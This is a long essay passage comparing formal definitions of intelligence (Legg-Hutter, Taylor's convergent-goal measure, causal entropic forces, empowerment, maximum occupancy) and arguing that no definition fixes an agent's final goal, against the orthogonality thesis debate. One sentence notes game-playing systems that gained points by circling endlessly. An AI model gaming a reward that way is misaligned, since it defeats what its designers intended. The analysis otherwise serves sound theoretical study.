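An obvious fix is to let the user of the measure choose the goal. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, which replaces rewards from the environment with a utility function over whole histories, could serve as a template. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, which draws environments from one probability distribution and goals from another, and averages the agent's performance over both. A variant also accounts for how much computation the agent uses. The measure separates goals from environments, but it still tests how well an agent pursues goals that someone else has picked, so a paperclip maximiser would score badly whenever the goal drawn was to make staples.

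Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, leave the goal open in a more thorough way. Their main complaint about the Legg-Hutter measure is that it treats the agent as something outside the world, with unlimited time to think and no risk of damage. An agent designed to maximise that measure would compute forever and never act. In their model, the world itself runs the agent's program, and can alter or destroy it. The designers choose only the initial program, up to some maximum length, and the laws of the world do the rest. The value of a history so far is

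V(past) = Σ ρ(next | past) × [γ × u(past, next) + V(past, next)]

"Next" is the next state of the agent's part of the world, and ρ is the probability that the world produces that state. The utility function u scores the history up to and including that state, and γ is the weight of that moment relative to others. The most intelligent agent is the initial program with the highest value.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The utility u is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. The best initial program is therefore the one whose heart survives longest, perhaps because it learns to dodge gliders, moving patterns that can destroy the heart. If u instead counted the live cells in the whole grid, a different program might be best.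 So the utility function is a parameter, as are the weights γ. Orseau and Ring add that the winning agent doesn't have to represent either of them. For example, the pattern that survives longest might contain nothing resembling a wish to survive.

If u is left open, there is no longer one scale of intelligence. Each utility function gives its own ranking, and if we judge every system by the function it does best on, even a stone counts as highly intelligent, because some function rewards staying in place. Prediction doesn't have this problem. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that there is one way to score predictions, by checking them against reality, whereas two minds that are both very good at steering the world may steer it to different places.

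### Scoring agents by what most of them need

In 2025, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to keep a single scale. She supports the Legg-Hutter measure's averaging over environments, because it avoids penalising agents that use good strategies and get unlucky. But she thinks scoring every agent by reward is a mistake. It is like calling a paperclip maximiser stupid because it makes hardly any staples.

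A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would still do many of the same things. Both would want energy, and if they were capable enough, both would harness the nuclear energy of stars. Taylor therefore suggests measuring an agent's intelligence by how strongly it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with a wide range of final goals. Because this measures a tendency, much as Legg and Hutter's measure uses an average, a single failure doesn't make an agent stupid. The two maximisers could get equal scores, and a reward seeker could match them if it was just as good at securing energy and other resources.

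Taylor calls this definition rough and sees a possible conceptual problem with it. The definition relies on an idea of what effective utility maximisers would tend to pursue, so it already assumes a particular view of agency.

In the comments, one reader objected that convergent instrumental goals exist only in problems with several steps. Someone who answers a single exam question and then leaves has no later use for spare energy, yet answering the question may take a great deal of intelligence. The reader argued that intelligence applies to agents playing any game, and that games with several turns are a special case, so Taylor had found a measure of intelligence rather than a definition.

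Taylor replied that the important problems usually have several steps, since inventing a new technology takes many steps, and that she was mainly interested in AI systems that could be dangerous because they pursue convergent goals. She allowed that a broader definition might cover the remaining cases. For single questions one could measure accuracy, but then a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would count as unintelligent, which is Alexander and Hutter's true-or-false problem again. Taylor's reply narrows the definition's scope without really answering the objection. This matters little for a theory of powerful long-term planners, but it means the definition covers only part of what people call intelligence.

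Another reader proposed that a system is more intelligent if it can steer towards a wider range of goal states, wherever its goals come from. Taylor asked whether a paperclip maximiser can steer towards a world with few paperclips. The whole agent never would. If it consists of separate goal and planning modules, the planning module could, but not every mind divides this way. She also noted that the idea resembles existing proposals to measure how many future states a system can reach.

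Taylor's own definition is not perfectly neutral between goals either. An agent that wants energy for its own sake will go on collecting it after a paperclip maximiser has stopped collecting energy and started using it, so the first agent will score higher on any scale that counts energy, even if it is no better at planning. Taylor doesn't give this example, but she discusses the general possibility that some goals lead to higher scores than others.

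### Looking for goals after fixing intelligence

Bostrom's thesis needs an account of final goals as well as intelligence. The final goal of an agent with an explicit utility function is easy to find, but Taylor asks what a mouse brain's final goals are. Evolution and learning may have given it something more like a table of how promising various situations are, with no separate list of things it wants for their own sake.

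Taylor's method starts with intelligence and looks for goals afterwards. The first step is to choose a type of agent, measure the intelligence of every agent of that type, and group those with the same score into what mathematicians call a level set. The next step is to find how the agents in a level set differ in ways that affect what they do. Paperclip and staple maximisers with the same design would behave alike for a very long time and then, late in the history of the universe, fill it with different objects. That difference is a good candidate for what people mean by a final goal.

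Taylor's agent that can go left or right is a simple example of this. The agent stores values for the start, left and right, but only the values of left and right can vary freely, because they determine the value of the start. An observer can recover a utility function for this agent by finding the values that are free to vary, even though nobody wrote one down. This gets harder in larger worlds. For example, if two states only ever lead to each other, they must have the same value, and there is no reason to call one the goal and the other a means to it.

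*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already addressed the related problem of judging from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal. It compares two descriptions of the system. One treats it as a device and lists which outputs follow which inputs, while the other treats it as an agent and names a function that it optimises. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each description. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid. Taylor's method starts with systems that an observer has already decided to treat as agents, and requires them to be equally intelligent before anyone compares their goals.

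The method can also test whether an agent's final goal affects its measured intelligence, by keeping the type of agent fixed and varying the goal. Some goals clearly lower the score. An agent that wants to die as quickly as possible will not accumulate much energy, and Taylor expects very impatient agents to score poorly too. Other goals may be "especially intelligent", meaning that agents pursuing them achieve far more convergent instrumental goals than most agents of the same type.

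Taylor imagines agents that all believe in Newton's physics and can only want particular arrangements of Newtonian matter. The real world follows quantum mechanics, and one agent happens to want an arrangement that is, unknown to it, a working quantum computer. Building it gives the agent computing power that the others never look for, and such computers may run more intelligent agents that build more computers. Taylor admits this case is weird, because the agent has to stay wrong about physics permanently. In a milder version, the agents want varied and interesting arrangements of matter, so they are more likely to stumble on quantum effects. In either version, it is debatable whether an agent has achieved a convergent instrumental goal if it creates more capable agents that want something else. Her rough guess is that especially intelligent goals will tend to involve valuing, for their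 own sake, conditions that increase the amount of intelligence in the universe.

These examples are consistent with the weak reading of the orthogonality thesis, since every agent in them could exist and a designer might make up for a bad goal with a better planner. They are harder to reconcile with the view that an agent's goal can change without changing its intelligence. They also make it harder to say what a typical goal is. A Newtonian observer might see a quantum agent with a randomly chosen goal as obsessed with a few very specific arrangements of matter. Taylor compares this to Bertrand's paradox, in which the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle can be 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how the chord is chosen. Similarly, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone has decided how to describe goals. Taylor thinks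 there may be a universal design for agents in which no goal is especially intelligent, but expects it to be difficult to find.

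## Intelligence defined as keeping future options open

Legg and Hutter's measure requires someone to decide what each environment rewards. Other researchers have tried to do without rewards by looking for an objective that any agent could work out from its own situation. Their candidate is the range of futures that remain open to the agent. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and entrepreneur, made the boldest version of this claim in 2013. According to Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he conjectured that intelligent behaviour in general emerges from an agent's effort to secure its future freedom of action.

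The idea has at least three mathematical versions, called causal entropic forces, empowerment and maximum occupancy. They count options differently, and agents built on them can behave quite differently in the same situation.

### Causal entropic forces

A stretched polymer chain pulls back because it has many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple it. Physicists call this pull an entropic force. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) applies the idea to future paths instead of present arrangements.

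They begin with path entropy, which measures how many different futures are open from a state within a given time, weighted by their probability. For a present state X and a horizon τ,

S(X, τ) = −k Σ P(path | X) × ln P(path | X)

The sum runs over all the paths the system could take during the time τ, and k is a physical constant that only sets the units. (Real paths vary continuously, so the exact version uses an integral.) If we drop k and use base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A state with four equally likely paths has a path entropy of 2 bits, and a state with two has 1 bit. If one of four paths has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, the path entropy is only 0.24 bits, because the future is nearly always the same.

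The force on the system is then

F(X, τ) = T × ∇S(X, τ)

The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest and is larger where the rise is steeper. T, which Wissner-Gross and Freer call the causal path temperature, sets how strong the force is. The horizon τ sets how far ahead the paths run, and changing it can change where the system goes. The force vanishes if τ is zero, or if everything is deterministic, since each state then has only one future. It also vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere, so there is no force on a particle in endless empty space until a modeller adds something like a wall.

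Wissner-Gross and Freer simulate a form of the force that averages the directions of small random kicks, giving more weight to kicks that open up a wider variety of paths. The force acts only on the parts of the system that the modellers select, but the paths include the movements of every part.

The simplest of their four simulations involves a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force moved the particle to the centre, the farthest position from the walls overall. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position would also drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

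The second system is a cart with a pole hinged to it, a standard test in control engineering. The pole started out hanging down, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little further effort. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but mostly in one direction, so its range of angular speeds would be narrower. The cart balanced the pole only if T was high enough for the force to overcome the energy needed to lift the pole, and τ was longer than the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

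The tool-use puzzle copies experiments on chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stands for the animal, a small disc for the tool, and a second small disc for the object the animal is after. This third disc rests inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the tool disc into the tube. The tool disc drove the third disc out, and the large disc could then push it around. Freeing the third disc raises the path entropy of the whole system because a loose disc has more possible futures than one stuck in a tube.

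In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sit in separate compartments, each with a lightweight handle. A string joins the handles and runs around a bar that carries a third disc, which neither of the others can reach. The force acted on the two discs independently. They lined up and pushed down on their handles together, which brought the third disc within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling together moved the third disc much more strongly than pulling alone or at different times. They also started the two discs in uneven positions, so the string would slip away from one of them unless the discs coordinated their timing.

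To their knowledge, no simple physical process had completed such tests of animal cognition before. They suggest that the same principle might provide a general model of adaptive behaviour, in which a real agent would estimate the force by sampling imagined futures from a model it had learned.

### Objections to the physics and to the examples

The physicist Hilbert Kappen raised the most damaging technical objection within the year. In *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (2013), he argues that the formula gives a force of zero in the systems that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe. In these systems, ordinary forces move the particle and random noise scatters it a little at every step. The path entropy is then the sum of the entropy added at each step, which depends only on how widely the noise scatters the particle.

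Suppose the noise scatters a particle over four equally likely positions at each step. Ten steps then add 20 bits of path entropy, wherever the particle begins. The other forces determine where the four positions are, but there are always four. If the noise is the same everywhere, so is the path entropy. It therefore has no gradient to push the particle towards the centre of the box.

Walls could change the path entropy if they absorbed the particle, because some paths would then end early. But Kappen says the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls, and in the published examples the particles bounce off them elastically. An elastic bounce turns a path into its mirror image and leaves the entropy unchanged. Kappen also considers continuous time. The path entropy then grows to infinity, so it is usually measured relative to a reference motion. This could produce a force, but Wissner-Gross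 and Freer don't specify a reference motion.

Kappen allows for one exception. If the entropy covers only some of the system's parts, the sum over steps no longer holds, and the force need not be zero. This exception might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles but not the particle or the pole, and the original paper never mentions such a condition. The simulated discs may still have moved as reported, but the published formula doesn't explain why, at least in the two simplest cases.

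In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) calls the claim about maximising the diversity of future paths only partially true, and compares the force with one from a different thermodynamic model. Researchers have still continued to use the original definition. In *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), for example, simulated agents estimate the path entropy at their location and follow its gradient.

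In the *New Yorker* article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) attack the larger claims and call the physics make-believe. A real gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box, and no law of physics makes an unaided cart balance a pole. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, replies that physicists have long explored what would happen if a system followed an invented rule, and that this is a good way to find out which assumptions a result needs. But Ball agrees that the promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, went too far when it announced software that could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so".

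Ball's defence works for the paper as exploratory physics, but a definition of intelligence by path entropy also has to fit the things people already recognise as intelligent. Marcus and Davis offer two cases that it doesn't seem to fit. An ape that can have either a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape, rather than waiting forever to keep both options open. People who marry aren't stupid for deliberately giving up options.

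A defender of the theory can answer both objections. The grape has more sugar, so it keeps the ape moving for longer, and marriage closes some possibilities while opening others. But Marcus and Davis complain that defenders can rescue the theory only by redefining what counts as an option in each case. A theory this flexible can fit almost any choice after the fact, so it predicts very little.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Causal Entropic Forces* similarly complained that anyone can run a simulation, see where the discs end up, and then call them a hand, a tool and a piece of food. This is a little unfair, since Wissner-Gross and Freer took their puzzles from real animal experiments. But nothing in the model makes the third disc food, and the large disc would free it in the same way if it represented a pebble.

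### Empowerment

Another participant in that discussion said that a group of researchers had been studying an "essentially identical concept", empowerment, for years. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent could influence what it will later perceive. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) first explains the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how their lives would go with or without one.

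Formally, the empowerment of an agent in state s is the most information that its next n actions can carry about its later state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, or how much you learn about one from the other. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), the variety of possible outcomes minus the uncertainty that remains once you know the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does.

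If every action has a certain result, nothing remains uncertain once you know the actions, and empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Consider a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, in which an agent can move left, stay or move right, and look two moves ahead. From the centre it can reach all five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From cell 2 or cell 4 it can reach four cells, which gives 2 bits. From either end it can reach only three, which gives 1.58 bits. An agent that moves to wherever its empowerment is highest will therefore walk to the centre. (If it could look four moves ahead, it could reach every cell from anywhere and would have no reason to move.)

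Empowerment and path entropy are less alike than the participant in the discussion suggested, because they treat noise very differently. Suppose the corridor floor is so slippery that every move lands the agent in a random cell. Uncertainty about where the agent lands is at its maximum, 2.32 bits, but knowing the action doesn't reduce it, so empowerment is zero. Path entropy would be high, because it counts futures whether or not the agent controls them.

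This difference also protects empowerment from Kappen's objection. For continuous systems, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calculates empowerment from how sensitive the future state is to the agent's actions. A nudge affects a balanced pole much more than a hanging one, even if the noise is the same, so empowerment can vary from state to state where path entropy does not. However, according to Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, a generalised form of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step formally corresponds to a controlled version of causal entropic forcing.

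Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, also used the cart and pole. They gave the system its equations of motion, a motor that could push the cart either way, and sensors. They had it increase only its empowerment, whereas an engineer would normally tell it to keep the pole upright. Later work has confirmed that empowerment is highest when the pole is upright, so an agent that increases its empowerment keeps the pole upright.

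They call empowerment a universal utility because the same formula applies to very different creatures. A bacterium in a sugary patch can survive longer and reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money in the bank can do more things. They present empowerment as a guide for situations in which an organism has no more specific drive, and expect particular tasks to be added to it. They don't claim that every intelligent agent ultimately wants empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for being prepared, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. They say the evidence so far is not conclusive for any of their hypotheses about empowerment's role in behaviour, evolution or AI.

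They also warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not pursue a goal that someone else has chosen if the goal lies in a state with low empowerment. If the only food in the corridor were in cell 1, and the model ignored hunger, the agent would walk to the centre and stay there. Engineers can get around this by using empowerment as preparation. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), for example, uses it to train an agent before its main task.

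### Maximum occupancy

An agent that has reached the state with the highest empowerment has many options and no reason to use any of them. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) regard this as a defect. They propose that the goal of behaviour is to keep doing many different things in many different situations, and they call this the maximum occupancy principle. On their account, food and safety matter only because they let an agent keep doing this.

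The value of a state s is the expected total

V(s) = Σ γ^t × [α × H(action) + β × H(next state)]

where t counts the steps from now. H(action) is the entropy of the agent's own choice at that step, which is highest when it picks among many actions at random. H(next state) is the uncertainty about what will happen once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety matters, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later steps.

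A small example shows how this produces both random and purposeful behaviour. Let α be 1, β be 0 and γ be 0.9. In a safe room with four actions always available, the agent does best by choosing among them at random. Each step is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, and the whole discounted future is worth ten times that, or 13.9. A dead agent has only one action, staying dead, so each step is worth ln 1, which is 0. Suppose the agent is at a fork where one action leads to the room and the other to death. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the state it leads to. The odds in favour of the room are therefore 4⁹ to 1, or 262,144 to 1, so the agent almost always chooses it.

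Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four rooms, each with a little food in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out died. The agent that followed the principle visited all four rooms and headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent that maximised food, with enough random moves added to make it survive equally long, spent most of its time beside one food source. An agent that moved purely at random starved before seeing much of the grid.

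In another grid, a simulated mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often drew the cat around an obstacle and then went for the unguarded food, circling clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive did the same, but went clockwise about 90% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot following the principle also learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so.

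In the cart and pole test, the agent "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of its track. The maximum occupancy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side within those limits, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. An empowerment agent held the pole close to upright, as Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart had done. Holding the pole upright gives the agent the most influence over what happens next, while swinging it lets the agent do a wider variety of things over time. Both could reasonably be called keeping one's options open, so defining intelligence by that phrase does not pick out a single quantity, and agents that maximise different versions of it will behave differently.

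Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues defend their version by proving that path entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few conditions: rarer paths must count for more, the measure must change smoothly, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its parts. Empowerment fails the last condition, but someone who cares about control has no particular reason to require that condition. The proof also doesn't determine the weights α and β.

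### What the modellers have to choose

Klyubin and colleagues say that they gave the cart no specific goal, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that they define no task. Both statements are true in the sense that nobody wrote down a preferred outcome. Marcus and Davis argue that whether the right behaviour emerges in the causal entropic simulations depends on how someone sets them up. The same is true of the later models, since changing their set-up changes the behaviour.

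The choice of variables alone can change where an agent goes. Empowerment counts only the outcomes that the agent's sensors can distinguish, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes this explicit by including a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Suppose that cell 1 of the corridor has a light switch, which the agent can press only from that cell, and that the agent's sensor detects only whether the light is on. The agent can control the light within two moves from cells 1 and 2, where its empowerment is 1 bit, but not from the other cells, where it is 0. It now prefers the left end of the corridor to the centre. By choosing this sensor, the modeller has made the agent seek control of the light without changing the corridor or the formula.

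Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their agent a pet, which wandered at random, and a lever that opened and closed a fence around it. The agent's state included the pet's location. When β was 0, only the variety of the agent's own actions counted, and it left the fence open about half the time. When β was 1, the pet's movements counted too, and the agent left the fence open almost all the time. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent favored the pet's freedom only because they had included the pet's location in its state and given β a positive value.

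An agent's behaviour can also depend on how the modeller lists its available actions. If a modeller splits "step left" into "step left with the left foot" and "step left with the right foot", a maximum occupancy agent gains an option and will be slightly more attracted to places where it can step left. An empowerment agent gains nothing unless its sensors can tell the two apart.

A small change in the formula can remove an agent's interest in staying alive. Machine-learning researchers often measure how random an agent's choices are relative to a default policy, such as choosing every available action equally often. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that using this default subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions from the value of each step. In the room with four actions, the value of a step falls from ln 4 to ln 4 − ln 4 = 0, the same as for a dead agent. The best policy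 is then to act at random everywhere, however close the agent is to death.

Boundaries and deadly states also explain much of the agents' behaviour. In the cart and pole experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose to make a tilt of more than 36 degrees fatal. They say that internal states such as energy, and deadly states such as starving or being eaten, are critical for producing interesting behaviour. Their agent would wander at random in open space without such constraints. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot see the whole state of the world and have to act on their beliefs about it. These agents also switch between looking for food and exploring, depending on their beliefs and how much energy they have left.

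One could defend the models by saying that walls, hunger and death are facts about the world, so including them describes the agent's situation and doesn't give it a goal. This is a good defence for walls, because a robot in a real room will meet them whatever anyone wants it to do. It is less convincing for the decision that the light or the pet counts, because the modeller left out countless other things in the world that could have been included.

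Death is the most difficult case, and Kiefer examines it most closely. He treats empowerment, maximum occupancy and active inference, a theory from neuroscience, as forms of one process, maximising entropy under some constraint. In active inference, the constraint is what the organism expects, since it acts to bring about the observations that its model of the world leads it to expect, including those that go with staying alive. In empowerment, the constraint is control, since an agent gets no credit for variety that its actions don't determine. Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy depends on a hidden constraint, although it appears to have none.

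The hidden constraint is the assumption that a dead agent has zero entropy forever. In a more realistic physical model, death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, and the total entropy of the system increases. Kiefer concludes that an agent that simply maximises entropy should be attracted to death. It avoids death only because the modeller has already divided the world into an agent with a set of possible actions and everything else, which amounts to building in a survival instinct.

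The choice between the room and death shows how much this matters. Let β be 1, so that unpredictable events count as well as actions, and suppose that a dead agent's remains undergo one of eight equally likely changes each step. Each step spent dead is now worth ln 8, while each step in the room is still worth ln 4, as long as actions there have predictable results. The odds now favour death by 2⁹ to 1, or 512 to 1.

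Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could reply that β is 0 in most of their experiments, as Kiefer acknowledges. At that setting only the agent's own actions count, and a corpse performs none, so its decay is irrelevant. This does keep the agent alive, but it does so by specifying whose actions count. That assumption is modest, since every theory of agents has to distinguish the agent from its surroundings. It still makes the survival of one particular body valuable, which entropy alone does not do.

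Kiefer keeps the approach despite this. He thinks exploration is at least as basic to agents as seeking rewards, and compares the drive that remains to Schopenhauer's "will to live", which takes different forms under different constraints. This claim is much weaker than Wissner-Gross's, because the constraints then explain much of what any particular agent does.

Someone could also accept nearly everything these models show about options and still regard keeping them open as an instrumental goal, as it is for the paperclip maximiser. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes this view, using the example of a program for Othello, a board game in which having more available moves than your opponent is a well-known advantage. But the winner is the player with more discs when neither player can move.

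## Whether a definition can settle what an agent wants

The option-keeping agents described so far behaved as they did because someone built a formula into them. The argument from definition goes much further, since it gives the same goal to every intelligent agent, whoever built it. With future freedom of action as the quantity X, it runs:

1. Intelligence is the maximising of future freedom of action.
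2. This agent is intelligent.
3. So this agent's utility function is its future freedom of action, and is not arbitrary.

The first premise is close to Wissner-Gross's own wording. In his 2013 talk *A new equation for intelligence*, he describes intelligence as a force "that acts so as to maximize future freedom of action" up to some time horizon, and compares his equation to E = mc².

The conclusion draws more on a blogger who writes as Insurrealist, quoted at length in Taylor (2025), *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*. Insurrealist, explaining Nick Land's ideas, defines intelligence as "the ability of a physical system to maximize its future freedom of action". The passage responds to the worry that nothing in the world gives an agent an ideal by which to rank its actions. This is a version of the is-ought problem, David Hume's point that facts alone don't establish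 what anyone ought to do. Insurrealist proposes that the agent look at all the games it could play (in a very abstract sense of "game") and all the actions it could take, and then "reverse-engineer a utility function that is most consistent with your observations", rather than look for one laid down in advance. Insurrealist says that this gets around the is-ought problem without refuting it, and that neural networks seem to do something similar.

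The passage doesn't specify which utility function such a search would find. Taylor suggests that the search needs a "meta-utility function", a standard for choosing among utility functions, and that a measure of intelligence is one candidate. If that measure is future freedom, the search leads to line 3.

### Having an ability and wanting to use it

Insurrealist defines intelligence as an ability, while the first premise describes an activity. A locksmith can be able to get into every house on the street without wanting to enter any of them. If intelligence is only the ability to secure future freedom, then lines 1 and 2 establish that the agent could secure a great deal of it, but not that it will try.

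Even if intelligent agents do act to secure freedom, line 3 doesn't follow, because a utility function describes what an agent values for its own sake. A miser and a couple saving for a house may have identical bank statements for ten years, until the couple buys the house. Both were increasing their financial freedom during those years, but only the miser had it as a final goal.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a critic could close this gap, and so undermine the orthogonality thesis, only by finding a problem-solving ability that depends on particular final goals, so that a system with other goals couldn't have or learn it. Dung is writing about moral goals, but the test applies equally well to freedom. A superintelligence might judge better than anyone which action keeps the most options open and still have no interest in taking it.

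Dung thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to increase a numerical reward, gives some reason to doubt that any ability depends on particular goals in this way. Engineers can train a system to excel at optimising more or less any reward function, provided that rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles, which is skilled pursuit of a pointless goal. But Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If it couldn't, that might support the argument, but it would be a discovery about how systems learn, which no definition could establish.

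### A maximiser without the label

The defender can insist that a system isn't intelligent unless it ultimately values its freedom, however capable it is. This makes line 3 true, but it also makes line 2 much harder to establish, because one now has to know what a machine ultimately wants before calling it intelligent, even after watching it invent fusion reactors.

If a definition of "intelligent" excludes the paperclip maximiser, the machine can still do everything it could do before, as can Arbital's builder of Dyson spheres. Armstrong offers to replace "intelligent" with "efficient agent" in case of such a dispute. The replacement doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis, because what matters is how well a system achieves its goals.

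Dung finds the same mistake in the hopeful argument that a superintelligence which knew the moral truth would act on it. The argument relies on the view, held by some philosophers, that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be motivated to do it. That view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, these philosophers can say that it never made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting."

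The closest philosophical parallel is a debate about constitutivism, the view that the requirements of rationality and morality follow from what it is to be an agent. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009) describes an objection by David Enoch, who imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to define agency. If told that it isn't an agent, it can reply that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". Enoch thinks the rules of agency bind only those with a reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess bind only those with a reason to play chess. Similarly, if a definition of intelligence excluded a paperclip maximiser because of its goal, the maximiser could accept that it isn't intelligent in that sense and keep making paperclips.

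Ferrero replies that someone can refuse to play chess while arguing about it, but nobody can argue about agency without being an agent. Playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to play are all things that agents do. Even someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do, which is asking for and weighing reasons.

If a defender borrows this reply, it supports much less than line 3. An agent needs some options in order to deliberate, but not as many as possible. Ferrero points out that people can decide to leave agency altogether, for a night by falling asleep or for good by suicide. Someone who does this keeps acting as an agent only for as long as the plan requires. A paperclip maximiser treats its options the same way when it keeps its factories until it is time to melt them down. Ferrero's reply is also aimed at a being that joins the argument and asks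 for reasons, whereas a paperclip maximiser can ignore the argument and keep making paperclips.

Paakkunainen (2018) defends constitutivism differently in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, arguing that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. By analogy, intelligent beings might have a reason to value freedom even if nobody has a reason to be intelligent. This may be right about reasons, but the orthogonality thesis concerns what a powerful system could want, and a system can have a reason that never motivates it.

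### Any behaviour fits some utility function

A separate problem with Insurrealist's proposal to work backwards to a utility function is that some utility function will always fit. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others.

Suppose an observer watches an agent turn left, right and right at three forks in a path. There are eight possible sequences of three turns. If a utility function assigns 1 to the observed sequence and 0 to the other seven, the agent has maximised its utility perfectly. The observer can construct such a function for an agent that tosses a coin at every fork, too. This method does not predict the fourth turn, because a function that ranks "left, right, right, left" highest and one that ranks "left, right, right,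 right" highest both fit everything the observer has seen.

A utility function rules out some behaviour only when someone limits what it may depend on. For example, a man might pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. If his utility may depend only on his drink and his money, no function fits, because coffee would have to rank above tea, cocoa above coffee, and tea above cocoa. If it may depend on the whole history, he could simply like swapping drinks. An observer can't tell from his behaviour which limit to use.

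Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have to make assumptions of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) includes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, among the methods based on the assumption that a reward or utility function can model human preferences well. This assumption can be sensible for a particular purpose, but researchers make it before the search begins, and it limits which functions they consider.

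Insurrealist might answer that the agent should survey all the games open to it, not just its own past moves. This is a better idea, and it does give future freedom special importance. Suppose an agent will later receive one of four goals, A, B, C or D, with equal chances, but must choose between two roads now. It can achieve A, B or C from the first road, but only D from the second. The first road gives it a 3/4 chance of success and the second a 1/4 chance, so it should take the first, which keeps more goals within reach.

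But the calculation depends on the agent not knowing its goal. If it already wants D, the first road is useless to it and the second is certain to succeed. Maximising future freedom makes sense for an agent that doesn't yet know what it wants, which is a much narrower claim than line 3. Even then, the answer depends on the odds. If D had a 90% chance of being the goal, the road with fewer options would be better. Listing the games doesn't settle which ones count or how much, so someone has to decide that.

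The is-ought problem arises again here. If Insurrealist is describing what agents already want, the proposal is an ordinary hypothesis about their behaviour and derives no "ought". If the proposal is advice to adopt whichever function the search produces, the agent can ask why it should. Taylor says she is asking only whether some goals lead to more intelligence, not whether optimising for it is good.

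She also guesses that the search would find something different. She suspects that the function reverse-engineered from her imaginary agents, which believe in Newton's physics, would look like a taste for exploring varied and interesting arrangements of matter, of the kind that happen to have large effects in the real, non-Newtonian world. That quantity is related to future freedom but distinct from it, and it depends on the agents' ontology, the set of things that exist according to their model of the world.

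### Whose freedom, over what, and for how long

Even if the defender could show that an intelligent agent must ultimately value future freedom, much about the agent's goal would still be undecided.

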